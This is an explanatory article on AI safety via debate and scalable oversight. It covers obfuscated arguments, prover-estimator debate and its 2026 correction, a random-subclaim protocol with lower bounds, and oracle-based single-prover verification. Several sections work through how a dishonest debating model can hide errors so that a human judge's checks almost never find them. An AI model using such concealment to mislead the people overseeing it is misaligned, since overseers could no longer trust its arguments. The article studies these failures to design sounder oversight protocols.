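With ten intervals and three levels, the chance of finding the factor is 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, the judge checks an interval that contains no factor and rules for the dishonest debater. It would take 693 debates, each with new guesses, to have an even chance of finding the factor. Checking all 1,000 final intervals would certainly find it.

The real case involves much larger numbers. For RSA-2048, a debate that divides the range into ten parts each round needs about 300 rounds to reach an interval that a person could check. A debate of that length is feasible, but the honest debater's chance of guessing the right part every time is below 1 in 10^290. The honest debater also can't find the flaw by doing the whole computation, as the opponent in the ledger example could, because searching for the factor would take far too long.

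A dishonest debater can also hide errors without cryptography. Suppose the debaters are counting the primes in a range of 1,024,000 numbers. Both know the correct total, but otherwise they can count exactly only in blocks of 1,000 and have to estimate anything larger. The dishonest debater claims eight primes too many. When it has to give a figure for each half of the range, it adds about four to each estimate, which is too little for the opponent to notice. When a half is split again, it adds about two to the estimate for each part. If the estimates are good, only about eight of the 1,024 blocks have a wrong count, and an opponent who has to guess which half to challenge at each step reaches one of them about once in 128 debates. Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which each random choice between two halves loses about half of the remaining errors.

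### The judge's dilemma

In the primality debate, the honest debater can argue in turn that N is not prime because the fast test shows it. To prove that the test is reliable, it claims that a lemma is true and that the test's reliability follows from the lemma. The dishonest debater replies that one of these two claims must be wrong but it can't tell which. The honest debater has to make the same complaint about the intervals.

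The judge therefore has two arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains a hidden flaw. Checking one step at random hardly helps, because every step in the honest argument will pass and so will 999 in 1,000 of the steps in the dishonest one.

If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, so the protocol is not sound. Rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw makes the protocol incomplete, because a dishonest debater can then defeat a true claim just by alleging a flaw. To reliably tell flawed arguments from sound ones, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debate would no longer save any work. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough resources for that, both sides could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

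A judge who knew how hard a flaw would be to find could avoid the dilemma. If any flaw would be easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one is good evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano concede that this reasoning would probably settle the primality debate, and they don't believe the example would defeat debate in practice. The proof that the test works is fairly short, so a mistake in it would soon be found, whereas factoring a huge number is known to be hard.

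The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the questions. Each argument had around 30 claims before it was half written, and many of those claims could undermine the conclusion if they were wrong. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. Even if each of the 30 claims had an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 74%. A dishonest debater who says there is probably a mistake somewhere will sound reasonable.

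Honest arguments become this long because experts, too, rely on learned shortcuts, which they must either justify to a layperson or do without. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows a layperson why.

### Why the theorem for unlimited debaters doesn't apply

The 2018 theorem shows that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. Obfuscated arguments don't contradict it, because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor N, choose the right interval every time and win. The proof doesn't cover an honest debater who can't do this, and such a debater may lose even to an opponent with no more computing power.

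Barnes and Christiano did not expect models to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that a model could use its own concepts to work through an argument too long to write out, much as a chess player can find a good move without examining every line of play. Cross-examination extended the theoretical result beyond PSPACE to *NEXP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long but can be checked step by step.

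They came to think this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*. For problems in this class, a prover writes out one proof of moderate length and a polynomial-time judge checks it using random choices. Following one branch of a huge argument then gives the judge no more assurance than a complete written proof could.

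Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might require an infeasible computation. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language and on questions unrelated to cryptography.

### Possible ways out

An honest debater might be able to sense that an argument is suspect even when it can't find the error. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looks like. A model trained on many arguments might have such an intuition in every field. The honest debater could then object to the kind of argument its opponent was using without naming a false step.

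But the judge would need a reason to believe the objection, since a dishonest debater can call an honest argument suspicious too. The evidence for an intuition is its success on past examples, and there are too many of these for the judge or the debaters to go through in a debate. Researchers would need another way to check what a model has learned from data. Barnes and Christiano were considering *learning the prior*, also called *imitative generalization*, in which people would examine the general assumptions behind a model's conclusions. In 2020 this was still an idea for further research.

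A later proposal is to test whether the dishonest debater can answer the questions it claims to answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this would work in the primality example. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The copy can't tell that this is a test. If the copy wrongly answers "no", the honest debater, who knows the factors, can prove the answer wrong.

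This requires test questions that have known answers and look just like the real ones. For some problems, nobody can produce such questions. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, the solver looks for an input that a scrambling function turns into a prescribed output, and creating a puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one. It is also unclear how to define "look just like the real ones" precisely for questions about physics or law.

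The remaining option is to restrict the arguments that debaters may use. An argument is safe if it is short enough to search completely, or if it can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a claim that most papers in a field support some conclusion. If a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support it and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so checking one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single misdescribed paper is enough to make the claim false, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

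Prover-estimator debate and its successor both impose a restriction of this kind, which weakens their completeness. A true claim fails if its only feasible argument depends on every step being right. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to pass. Li and colleagues have since proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can avoid the search that such fragile arguments require.

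## Can a debate stay sound when errors are hidden?

When Barnes argued against the false explanation of the two pipes, she was fairly sure it was wrong, but the rules gave her no credit because she couldn't name the faulty step. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, lets the opponent use this kind of knowledge. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then bets that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover has no bet it can expect to win.

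The main theorem of the 2025 preprint depended on a flawed definition of a stable argument. The researchers published a correction in July 2026 that keeps the protocol's structure but changes the payoffs and the amount of computing the estimator may need.

### The rules of the bet

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to q subclaims into a verdict on the claim above them. In a review of published research, for example, the rule might be that a claim is true if most of the papers support it. Everyone also agrees on the number of rounds, d, and on a number ρ that limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors. The debate then goes as follows:

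1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability p of yes. The prover receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gave to its answer.
2. The prover bets that p is too low, too high or about right, and lists q subclaims that should settle the matter.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
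4. A random draw from these probabilities selects one combination. The agreed rule turns it into a verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false, and this verdict settles the bet on p.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the models return to step 2.
6. After d rounds, the prover makes a last bet, and a human judge settles it by deciding the remaining claim.

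The prover has to supply its evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust the evidence to suit the line of argument it has taken. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. Counting the rounds down from d to 0, the bet in round k pays the prover

ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p),

where v is the verdict and a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening reward is at most 1/256, and the four bets have stakes of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

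### What an honest prover earns

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the verdict. More precisely, if the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, its probability for the main claim is off by at most ρε.

Suppose the prover truthfully says that most papers in a field support a modelling assumption. The argument has ρ = 4 and the debate has only one round of subclaims, so the opening reward is at most 1/16 and the bets have stakes of 1/4 and 1. The estimator falsely says that the claim has a 20% chance of being true. It must then give probabilities for the individual papers, and it can either report these honestly or understate them to match its first answer.

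| Estimator's behaviour | Opening reward | Bet on the main claim | Bet on one paper | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Says 20%, then understates the papers to match | 0.0125 | 0 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.2125 |

In the last case, the estimator's error about the main claim is 0.8. Stability means that its error about at least one paper must be at least a quarter as large. The prover picks the largest error, and the human judge confirms that the paper supports the claim. The estimator loses at least 0.15 by lying, whichever way it proceeds, because the stakes grow as fast as the errors can shrink in a stable argument. Its best strategy against an honest prover is therefore to be honest too.

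### Why hiding a flaw earns nothing

Now suppose the claim is false. It depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. With three levels of such claims, as in the small primality debate, an opponent who had to choose one subclaim at each level would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

An estimator can instead give the main claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, each with equal probability. Every subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, which matches what both models know. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 of it once in ten, which averages zero, as does the opposite bet. Two levels further down, each subclaim has a 99.9% chance of being true. The human judge will find nothing wrong in 999 debates out of 1,000, but the prover still gains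 nothing on average because the estimator predicted that rate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare judging an argument with hidden errors to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Even without finding a bug, a reviewer can reasonably give the code a low chance of working.

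The estimator would lose if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. The prover would pick the false subclaim, bet that 90% was too high and collect most of the stake. To prevent this, the estimator's probabilities have to be *indistinguishable* from the truth, which means that no test available to the prover can tell them apart on average. Let h(x) be the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims of question x. For every test f that the prover could carry out, with results between −1 and 1, the condition is

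| E[f(x, correct answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))] | < δ,

where E is the average over the questions and the random draws. Each of the prover's bets is a test of this kind. If the estimator is also consistent from one round to the next, no bet earns more than 2δ on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists for every fixed prover. They start by giving all combinations of answers equal probability. If some test built from the prover can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities slightly to defeat that test, then look for another. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of adjustments it needs. Each adjustment adds a small component that can call the prover, so the finished estimator needs only limited computation beyond the prover's own.

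But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find it some other way. (For a first attempt to train such a game with language models, see Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*.)

The proof also assumes the estimator has access to everything the prover can work out. When a reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. He thinks a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. A stronger or very different prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

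### The theorem and its price

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts.

- *Completeness.* Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does.
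- *Soundness.* For every prover and every η > 0, there is an estimator of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that keeps the prover's average payoff below P[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here n is the length of the question, and the size is the number of elementary steps, each of which may call the prover. A prover that always lies therefore earns less than η, while an honest one earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that lower bound is 1/256, in a game whose last bet has a stake of 1.

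Such a small margin makes training demanding. A second theorem covers a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first. If each model is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best possible payoff, and the completeness conditions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers wrongly on less than a fraction 5ε of questions. To get this bound below 5% in the example, training would have to bring both models within 1/25,600 of their best payoffs.

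The estimator's size is an even bigger problem. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and the estimator outputs a probability for each. The proof's method of finding these probabilities contributes the rest of the factor 2^(3q), which exceeds a billion at q = 10. With the same accuracy of 1/25,600, the full bound is about 6 × 10^19 times n, not counting the constant that O(·) omits. With 99 subclaims, 2^(3q) alone has 90 digits. The bound comes from a general construction that works against any prover, so a trained estimator might be far smaller. But the theorem gives no practical assurance unless arguments have only a few subclaims at each level.

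Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. A payoff well below the honest level would mean that the prover often lies or that the questions don't meet the theorem's conditions. This check requires precise measurement, because being right on only 95% of questions lowers the limit on the prover's payoff by about 0.0002. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, it would take about 260,000 debates to reduce the standard error to that size. The check also requires a good estimator, since a liar can earn a high payoff against a poor one.

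### What the correction changed

The 2025 version required the error in the verdict to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims, and in the main theorem it had to be half as large. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true should give the main claim, say, a 95% chance. A majority vote over many papers easily meets this requirement if the papers' errors are independent.

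But an estimator can also assign a 90% chance to all the papers being right and a 10% chance to all of them being wrong. Each paper still has a probability of 90%, and now so does the main claim. The old definition covered only estimators whose *conditional* probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones) were all close to the truth. In this example, if the first paper is wrong, all the others are certain to be wrong, so the definition placed no limit on the resulting error.

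The corrected definition uses each subclaim's *marginal* (overall) probability. An estimator can always make its errors coincide, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose verdict could change. Errors may now grow by a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the main claim, and the stakes grow at the same rate to compensate. The honest payoff changed from roughly 1/n to 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator's size from a multiple of 2^(2q) to a multiple of 2^(3q).

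### When the argument is fragile

An honest prover needs a stable argument to earn its payoff, but the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds without one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

Suppose that a true claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, and the prover knows that they are. The estimator predicts that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. These predictions are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from its bet on the main claim. The prover then picks a subclaim, which the estimator considers 99% likely to be true, and earns 0.01 when the judge confirms it. In the one-round debate with ρ = 4, a stable argument would have earned the prover at least 0.0625.

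The estimator's probabilities here follow the same pattern as the honest estimator's did against an obfuscated argument. When every subclaim has to be true, the estimator can always say that one of them is probably wrong, and the prover can do little to rebut this even when it has made no mistake.

This failure is "safe" only in the narrow sense that it doesn't reward lies. A prover that gets almost no reward for either the truth or a lie has little incentive to tell the truth, so training on such questions might not change its behaviour.

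### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for stable arguments in October 2026. It has no estimates and no bets. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim to examine:

1. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, its answers must lead to the verdict it is defending.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in these answers. If the result is greater than ρ, the prover loses immediately.
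3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The prover has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

The calculation in step 2 gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If changing the answers to some set of subclaims would flip the verdict, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. The opponent then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

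If the verdict is false, some of the prover's answers must be false too, and correcting them all would flip the verdict. The false answers have a combined weight of at least 1, and all the answers together weigh at most ρ, so the opponent picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which answers are false. When it does, the prover has to defend a false claim again in the next round. The chance of exposing the lie after d rounds is at least (1/ρ)^d.

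When the claim is that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, a prover that lies by listing two thirds of them has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. The opponent therefore draws a misdescribed one from the list with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, so ρ is 4. (With exactly 66 papers, it is about 3.9.)

Deciding what a paper supports may require two more levels of subclaims. If each has the same structure, a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. A false claim may therefore survive 63 runs in 64, so the protocol's soundness depends on repetition. After 293 runs with fresh random choices, the chance of exposing the claim reaches 99%. An honest prover never loses a run, so requiring a prover to win all 293 never rejects an honest one. These runs need 293 human judgments, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims for every claim, has 99³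 = 970,299 final claims.

The work the protocol saves depends on how many papers the prover can honestly list. The table assumes the same structure at all three levels.

| What the claim needs | Papers the prover lists as supporting it | Errors that could make it false | ρ | Chance that one run exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers | 99 | 50 | About 2 | At least 1/8 |
| Most of 99 papers | 66 | 17 | About 4 | At least 1/64 |
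| Most of 99 papers | 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 1/125,000 |
| All 99 papers | 99 | 1 | 99 | At least 1/970,299 |

If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but a protocol with ρ = 4 rejects the argument. The prover can't fix this by exaggerating. If it lists 66 papers, 16 of them don't support the claim, and one random draw from the list picks one of those 16 about a quarter of the time.

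The human side has to approve the rule and confirm that the subclaims settle the main claim. Most papers in a field could support a wrong assumption, and a debate that counted them correctly would then reach the wrong conclusion. The sensitivity calculation can also require a lot of computation. It takes one line for a majority vote, but an unusual rule over q subclaims may have up to 2^q sets that flip the verdict.

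### Comparing the two protocols

Fractional block sensitivity and ρ-stability are the same quantity. An estimator can flip the verdict while staying close to the truth on each subclaim only by spreading its errors over the sets of subclaims that flip it, and the best such spread has the same value as the opponent's best set of weights. The two protocols therefore handle the same arguments.

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee, so in the equilibrium example above, the prover may be wrong on almost 5% of questions. Its successor, the protocol of Li and colleagues, has a worst-case guarantee, with a 1/64 chance of exposure for every false claim. This holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, because the opponent chooses at random and doesn't need to predict what the prover knows.

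The opponent's strategy also works against every prover, because the opponent calculates its weights from the argument it is given. An estimator has to suit a particular prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, but for the prover this holds only if it can work out a stable argument for the correct answer. Without one, an honest prover loses immediately. A prover that invented a stable-looking argument for the wrong answer might survive as many as 63 of every 64 runs, so training on single runs could reward the lie. Developers would have to use enough runs that training no longer rewards the lie, or leave such questions out of training.

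### Why no protocol can search less

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if human judgment is a black box. Take a claim that is true according to the human judgments, and suppose that every step of the argument for it has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker asks m questions about human judgments. There is then another possible set of human judgments that would make the claim false, and the checker's chance of accepting differs between the two cases by at most m/ρ^d. To give the right verdict in both cases with an error of at most ε, it needs

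m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d

questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 1%, this is 63 questions, compared with the 293 that the protocol uses. For the 50-of-99 argument it is 122,500.

The proof relies on the checker having only m questions to spread over the final claims. If the argument is sensitive, there is some set of final claims that could overturn the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to ask about. Changing the human judgments on that set makes the conclusion false, and the checker notices only if it happens to ask about a claim in the set. The result holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, can question the prover freely and has an honest opponent's help. It assumes that the final claims are all different questions.

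The lower bound counts questions asked by the opponent as well as by the judge. Cross-examination could reduce the judge's share to a single question, but the debaters would still have to work through the entire tree. The bound therefore applies mainly to how much the models have to compute, and the human may have much less work to do.

A black box allows any judgment to change while all the others stay the same, but real judgments are connected. For example, a reviewer who accepts a method in one paper will probably accept it in the next. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can only do better by assuming something about how human judgments relate. They think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, as the classical theorems would require, though a weaker assumption might be enough. For single-prover protocols, Chen and colleagues have already tried assuming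 that the oracle has an algebraic structure.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes called the formalization a big accomplishment but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found it a bit misleading that the paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation.

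Her reason was that completeness had always been the difficulty, since a judge can achieve soundness by rejecting every suspicious argument. Prover-estimator debate still can't identify honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she pointed out that it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's 2020 examples.

Irving agreed with her. He said scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and his team wanted more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to test for it. Jacob Pfau was less ready to agree. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that the problem affected only completeness, and that the result should be significant news to them. He also asked whether Barnes doubted that the small estimators in the proof were small enough to matter in practice. The factor 2^(3q) would make that doubt reasonable.

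The theorem guarantees a payoff for honest provers with stable arguments, which a judge who rejected every suspicious argument would not. But the 2026 lower bound supports Barnes on the arguments she was concerned about. It shows that if the models can learn about human judgments only by asking, no protocol can tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one without a large search.

Barnes hoped that obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because it is hard to construct obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims or because models can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. There are counterexamples, though. For instance, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations may translate a word correctly and still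 have no short argument for its choice.

She also hoped for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can see which interval contains a factor of a huge number. The lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because the bound assumes an opponent with no prior knowledge of the answers. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether a protocol could use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

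### Which arguments are stable?

Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence are the most promising candidates for the stability that the protocols require. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, researchers often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the conclusion has at least some of this stability. Li and colleagues argue that when each step of an argument depends on fuzzy human judgment, people should distrust the argument if it lacks stability, regardless of what the protocols require.

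The 2025 preprint proposes creating stability by replacing each judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. If 99 pieces all agree, ρ is only about 2. But the pieces have to be independent. If 66 papers all use the same faulty dataset, a judge may correctly find that each one supports a claim that is false. Neither protocol checks for independence, so the method that makes true claims easier to defend can also lead the judge to accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety then depends on someone knowing that the evidence is independent, and they leave open how a judge could find out.

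In some fields it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence. Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural or standard, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

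Stability is also of little use if the argument is enormous or the prover can't answer its subclaims. Barnes stressed that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying. Irving added that the prover must know the answers. Without this requirement, it could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that spreads every error over many places. In theory this would produce plenty of evidence, but neither model could compute it.

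Long deductive proofs are the clearest unstable case. Barnes noted that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition includes such proofs but does not reduce the work of checking them. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the prover splits it into ten parts at each of three levels, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is 1,000. To keep the error to at most 1%, a checker has to ask at least 980 questions, nearly one for each step. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge avoids this work, but only for proofs short enough to write out in full.

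Many practical claims, like proofs, fail if a single part is wrong. This is true of the claim that every clause of a contract is right, or that a piece of software has no security holes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give tests as an example of how a programmer could convince an uncertain reviewer, since tests can provide stable evidence that a program usually works. But a program that behaves well in almost every test may still have the one hole that an attacker needs. Replacing "there are no holes" with "nearly all the tests pass" makes the argument stable by changing the claim.

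## Can a single untrusted model be checked without an opponent?

A developer may have no second model that can find the first one's mistakes, or may not trust the second model it has. Complexity theory offers protocols that need no opponent. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that interactive proofs with a single prover of unlimited computing power can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Debate between two such models can settle the same problems, so by this measure a second model does not extend the range of problems that can be checked.

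But the theorem doesn't carry over to contracts or research reviews, because its verifier needs a complete mathematical description of the task.

### How one prover convinces a verifier

The proof of Shamir's theorem turns logic into arithmetic. For example, the formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which has the same values when 1 means true and 0 means false. The formula is true for three of the four combinations of x and y, so the four values of the expression add up to 3. Suppose the prover claims they add up to 4. All calculations use remainders after division by 101, which leaves 101 numbers to choose from.

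1. The verifier asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The right answer is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of x, or 3 in all. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a number at random, say x = 7. The right formula gives 8, but the prover's gives 15, so the prover now has to defend 15.
3. The prover sends a formula in y for x = 7. The right one is 7 − 6y, which adds up to 8 over the two values of y. The prover needs 15 and sends y + 7.
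4. The verifier picks y = 5, where the prover's formula gives 12. It works out x + y − xy itself, gets −23, which is the same as 78 here, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover gets away with a lie in any one round with probability at most 1/101. With 100 variables, the prover has to add up 2^100 values, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end.

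In that last calculation, the verifier evaluates the formula at x = 7 and y = 5, which are neither true nor false. It can do this because it has the formula. Now suppose a lawyer's judgment replaces the word "or", so that x and y are two facts about a clause and the lawyer says whether they make the clause unfair. The lawyer can answer for each combination of true and false, but nobody can say what the lawyer's answer would be for 7 and 5.

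### Why results about oversight should relativize

A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when everyone involved can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but the corresponding theorem for debate does. This is because two debaters can narrow their dispute to a single question, which the judge can then put to the oracle.

Chen and colleagues build on Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall's requirement, from *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The argument is that oversight depends on human judgments and other outside resources, which nobody can write down as a formula. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the further reason that nobody knows what capabilities future models will have.

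The requirement is too strict for tasks that consist entirely of code. A neural network is a long calculation with known numbers, and Chiesa and colleagues cite cryptographic proofs that a given network, even a large language model, produced a given output. Such a proof would show that the model wrote a contract, but not that the contract's clauses are fair.

### Why one prover isn't always enough

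Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. They add that this holds even if the protocol only has to guard against dishonest provers with limited computing power. (ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random and unrelated to each other.)

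The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. Suppose a contract passes only if a lawyer would accept each of its 1,000 clauses, and the lawyer would reject only clause 700. The prover can send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if the lawyer accepted clause 700. However the verifier questions the prover, it can detect the difference only by asking the lawyer about that clause. If the verifier asks about ten clauses chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of including clause 700. To raise that chance to 95%, it has to ask about 950.

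An opponent that has read the contract can point to clause 700. Without an opponent, a protocol has to rely on an assumption about the task or the oracle. Chen and colleagues first consider computations in which a few wrong answers don't matter, then oracles for which a single wrong answer shows up almost everywhere.

### Spot checks

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction to get a false output accepted, and random checks can detect false answers when they are that common.

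Suppose a model reads 10,000 public comments on a draft law and claims that most oppose it, but a human reader would count only 4,500 as opposed. The model has to misreport at least 501 comments to reach a majority, which is just over 5% of the total. A verifier that reads one comment at random misses the lie with a probability of about 0.95. The probability of missing it 59 times in a row is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so 59 checks catch the lie with a probability of 95%, and 90 checks catch it with a probability of 99%.

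| Share of answers that a cheating prover must falsify | Checks to catch it with 95% probability | Checks to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers don't depend on the total number of answers. If there were ten million comments instead of ten thousand, 59 checks would still be enough.

### Tying the answers to the verdict

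Spot checks work only if the prover settles on its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The verifier also has to know that these answers really lead to the claimed output. That is easy for a vote count, but in general it may take a long calculation that the verifier can't repeat. Chen and colleagues' main protocol deals with both problems:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sorts the list into levels, so that a question depends only on answers from lower levels, and sends the verifier a checksum of each level.
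2. The two run an *interactive proof of proximity*, a type of proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. If the list differs from every list that leads to the claimed output in more than a fraction ε of its entries, the verifier almost certainly rejects it.
3. The prover reveals the entries that the verifier needs. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.
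4. The verifier makes sure that these were the right questions to ask. Questions on the lowest level depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof is enough. For higher levels, the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on the level below.

If the claim is false, robustness means that the list of true answers is far from every list that leads to the claimed output. The verifier would therefore reject if it read a few true entries. Steps 3 and 4 keep the prover from substituting false entries.

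The checksums close a loophole in step 4. A proof of proximity tolerates a few wrong answers on a lower level, and these could change the questions on the next level. Without the checksums, the prover could prepare several slightly different lists and choose one after seeing the verifier's request. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, and two different lists that are both close to a third always have different checksums, so the prover is bound to one list.

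This protocol needs fewer human answers but requires a lot of computation from the verifier. The length of the checksums is proportional to ε times the number of oracle answers, and that product is 500,000 for ten million answers and ε = 5%. A second version of the protocol avoids this with cryptography. The prover sends a short fingerprint (a hash) of the entire list and can later reveal any entry with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The verifier checks 2/ε random entries, or 40 if ε is 5%.

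### When one wrong answer shows up everywhere

The other case needs no robustness, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree k agree in at most k places, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. If even one answer is false, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the verifier can detect the error by asking a single question at a random point. If the polynomials have a degree of at most a billion and there are 2^128 points to choose from, the probability that a false answer goes undetected is at most about 3 in 10^30.

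The random point is usually not a real question, like x = 7 and y = 5 in the earlier example, but the oracle must still be able to answer there. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard method can extend any database to such points. But each new value is a weighted sum over all the entries, so someone the verifier trusts has to calculate it. They see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure.

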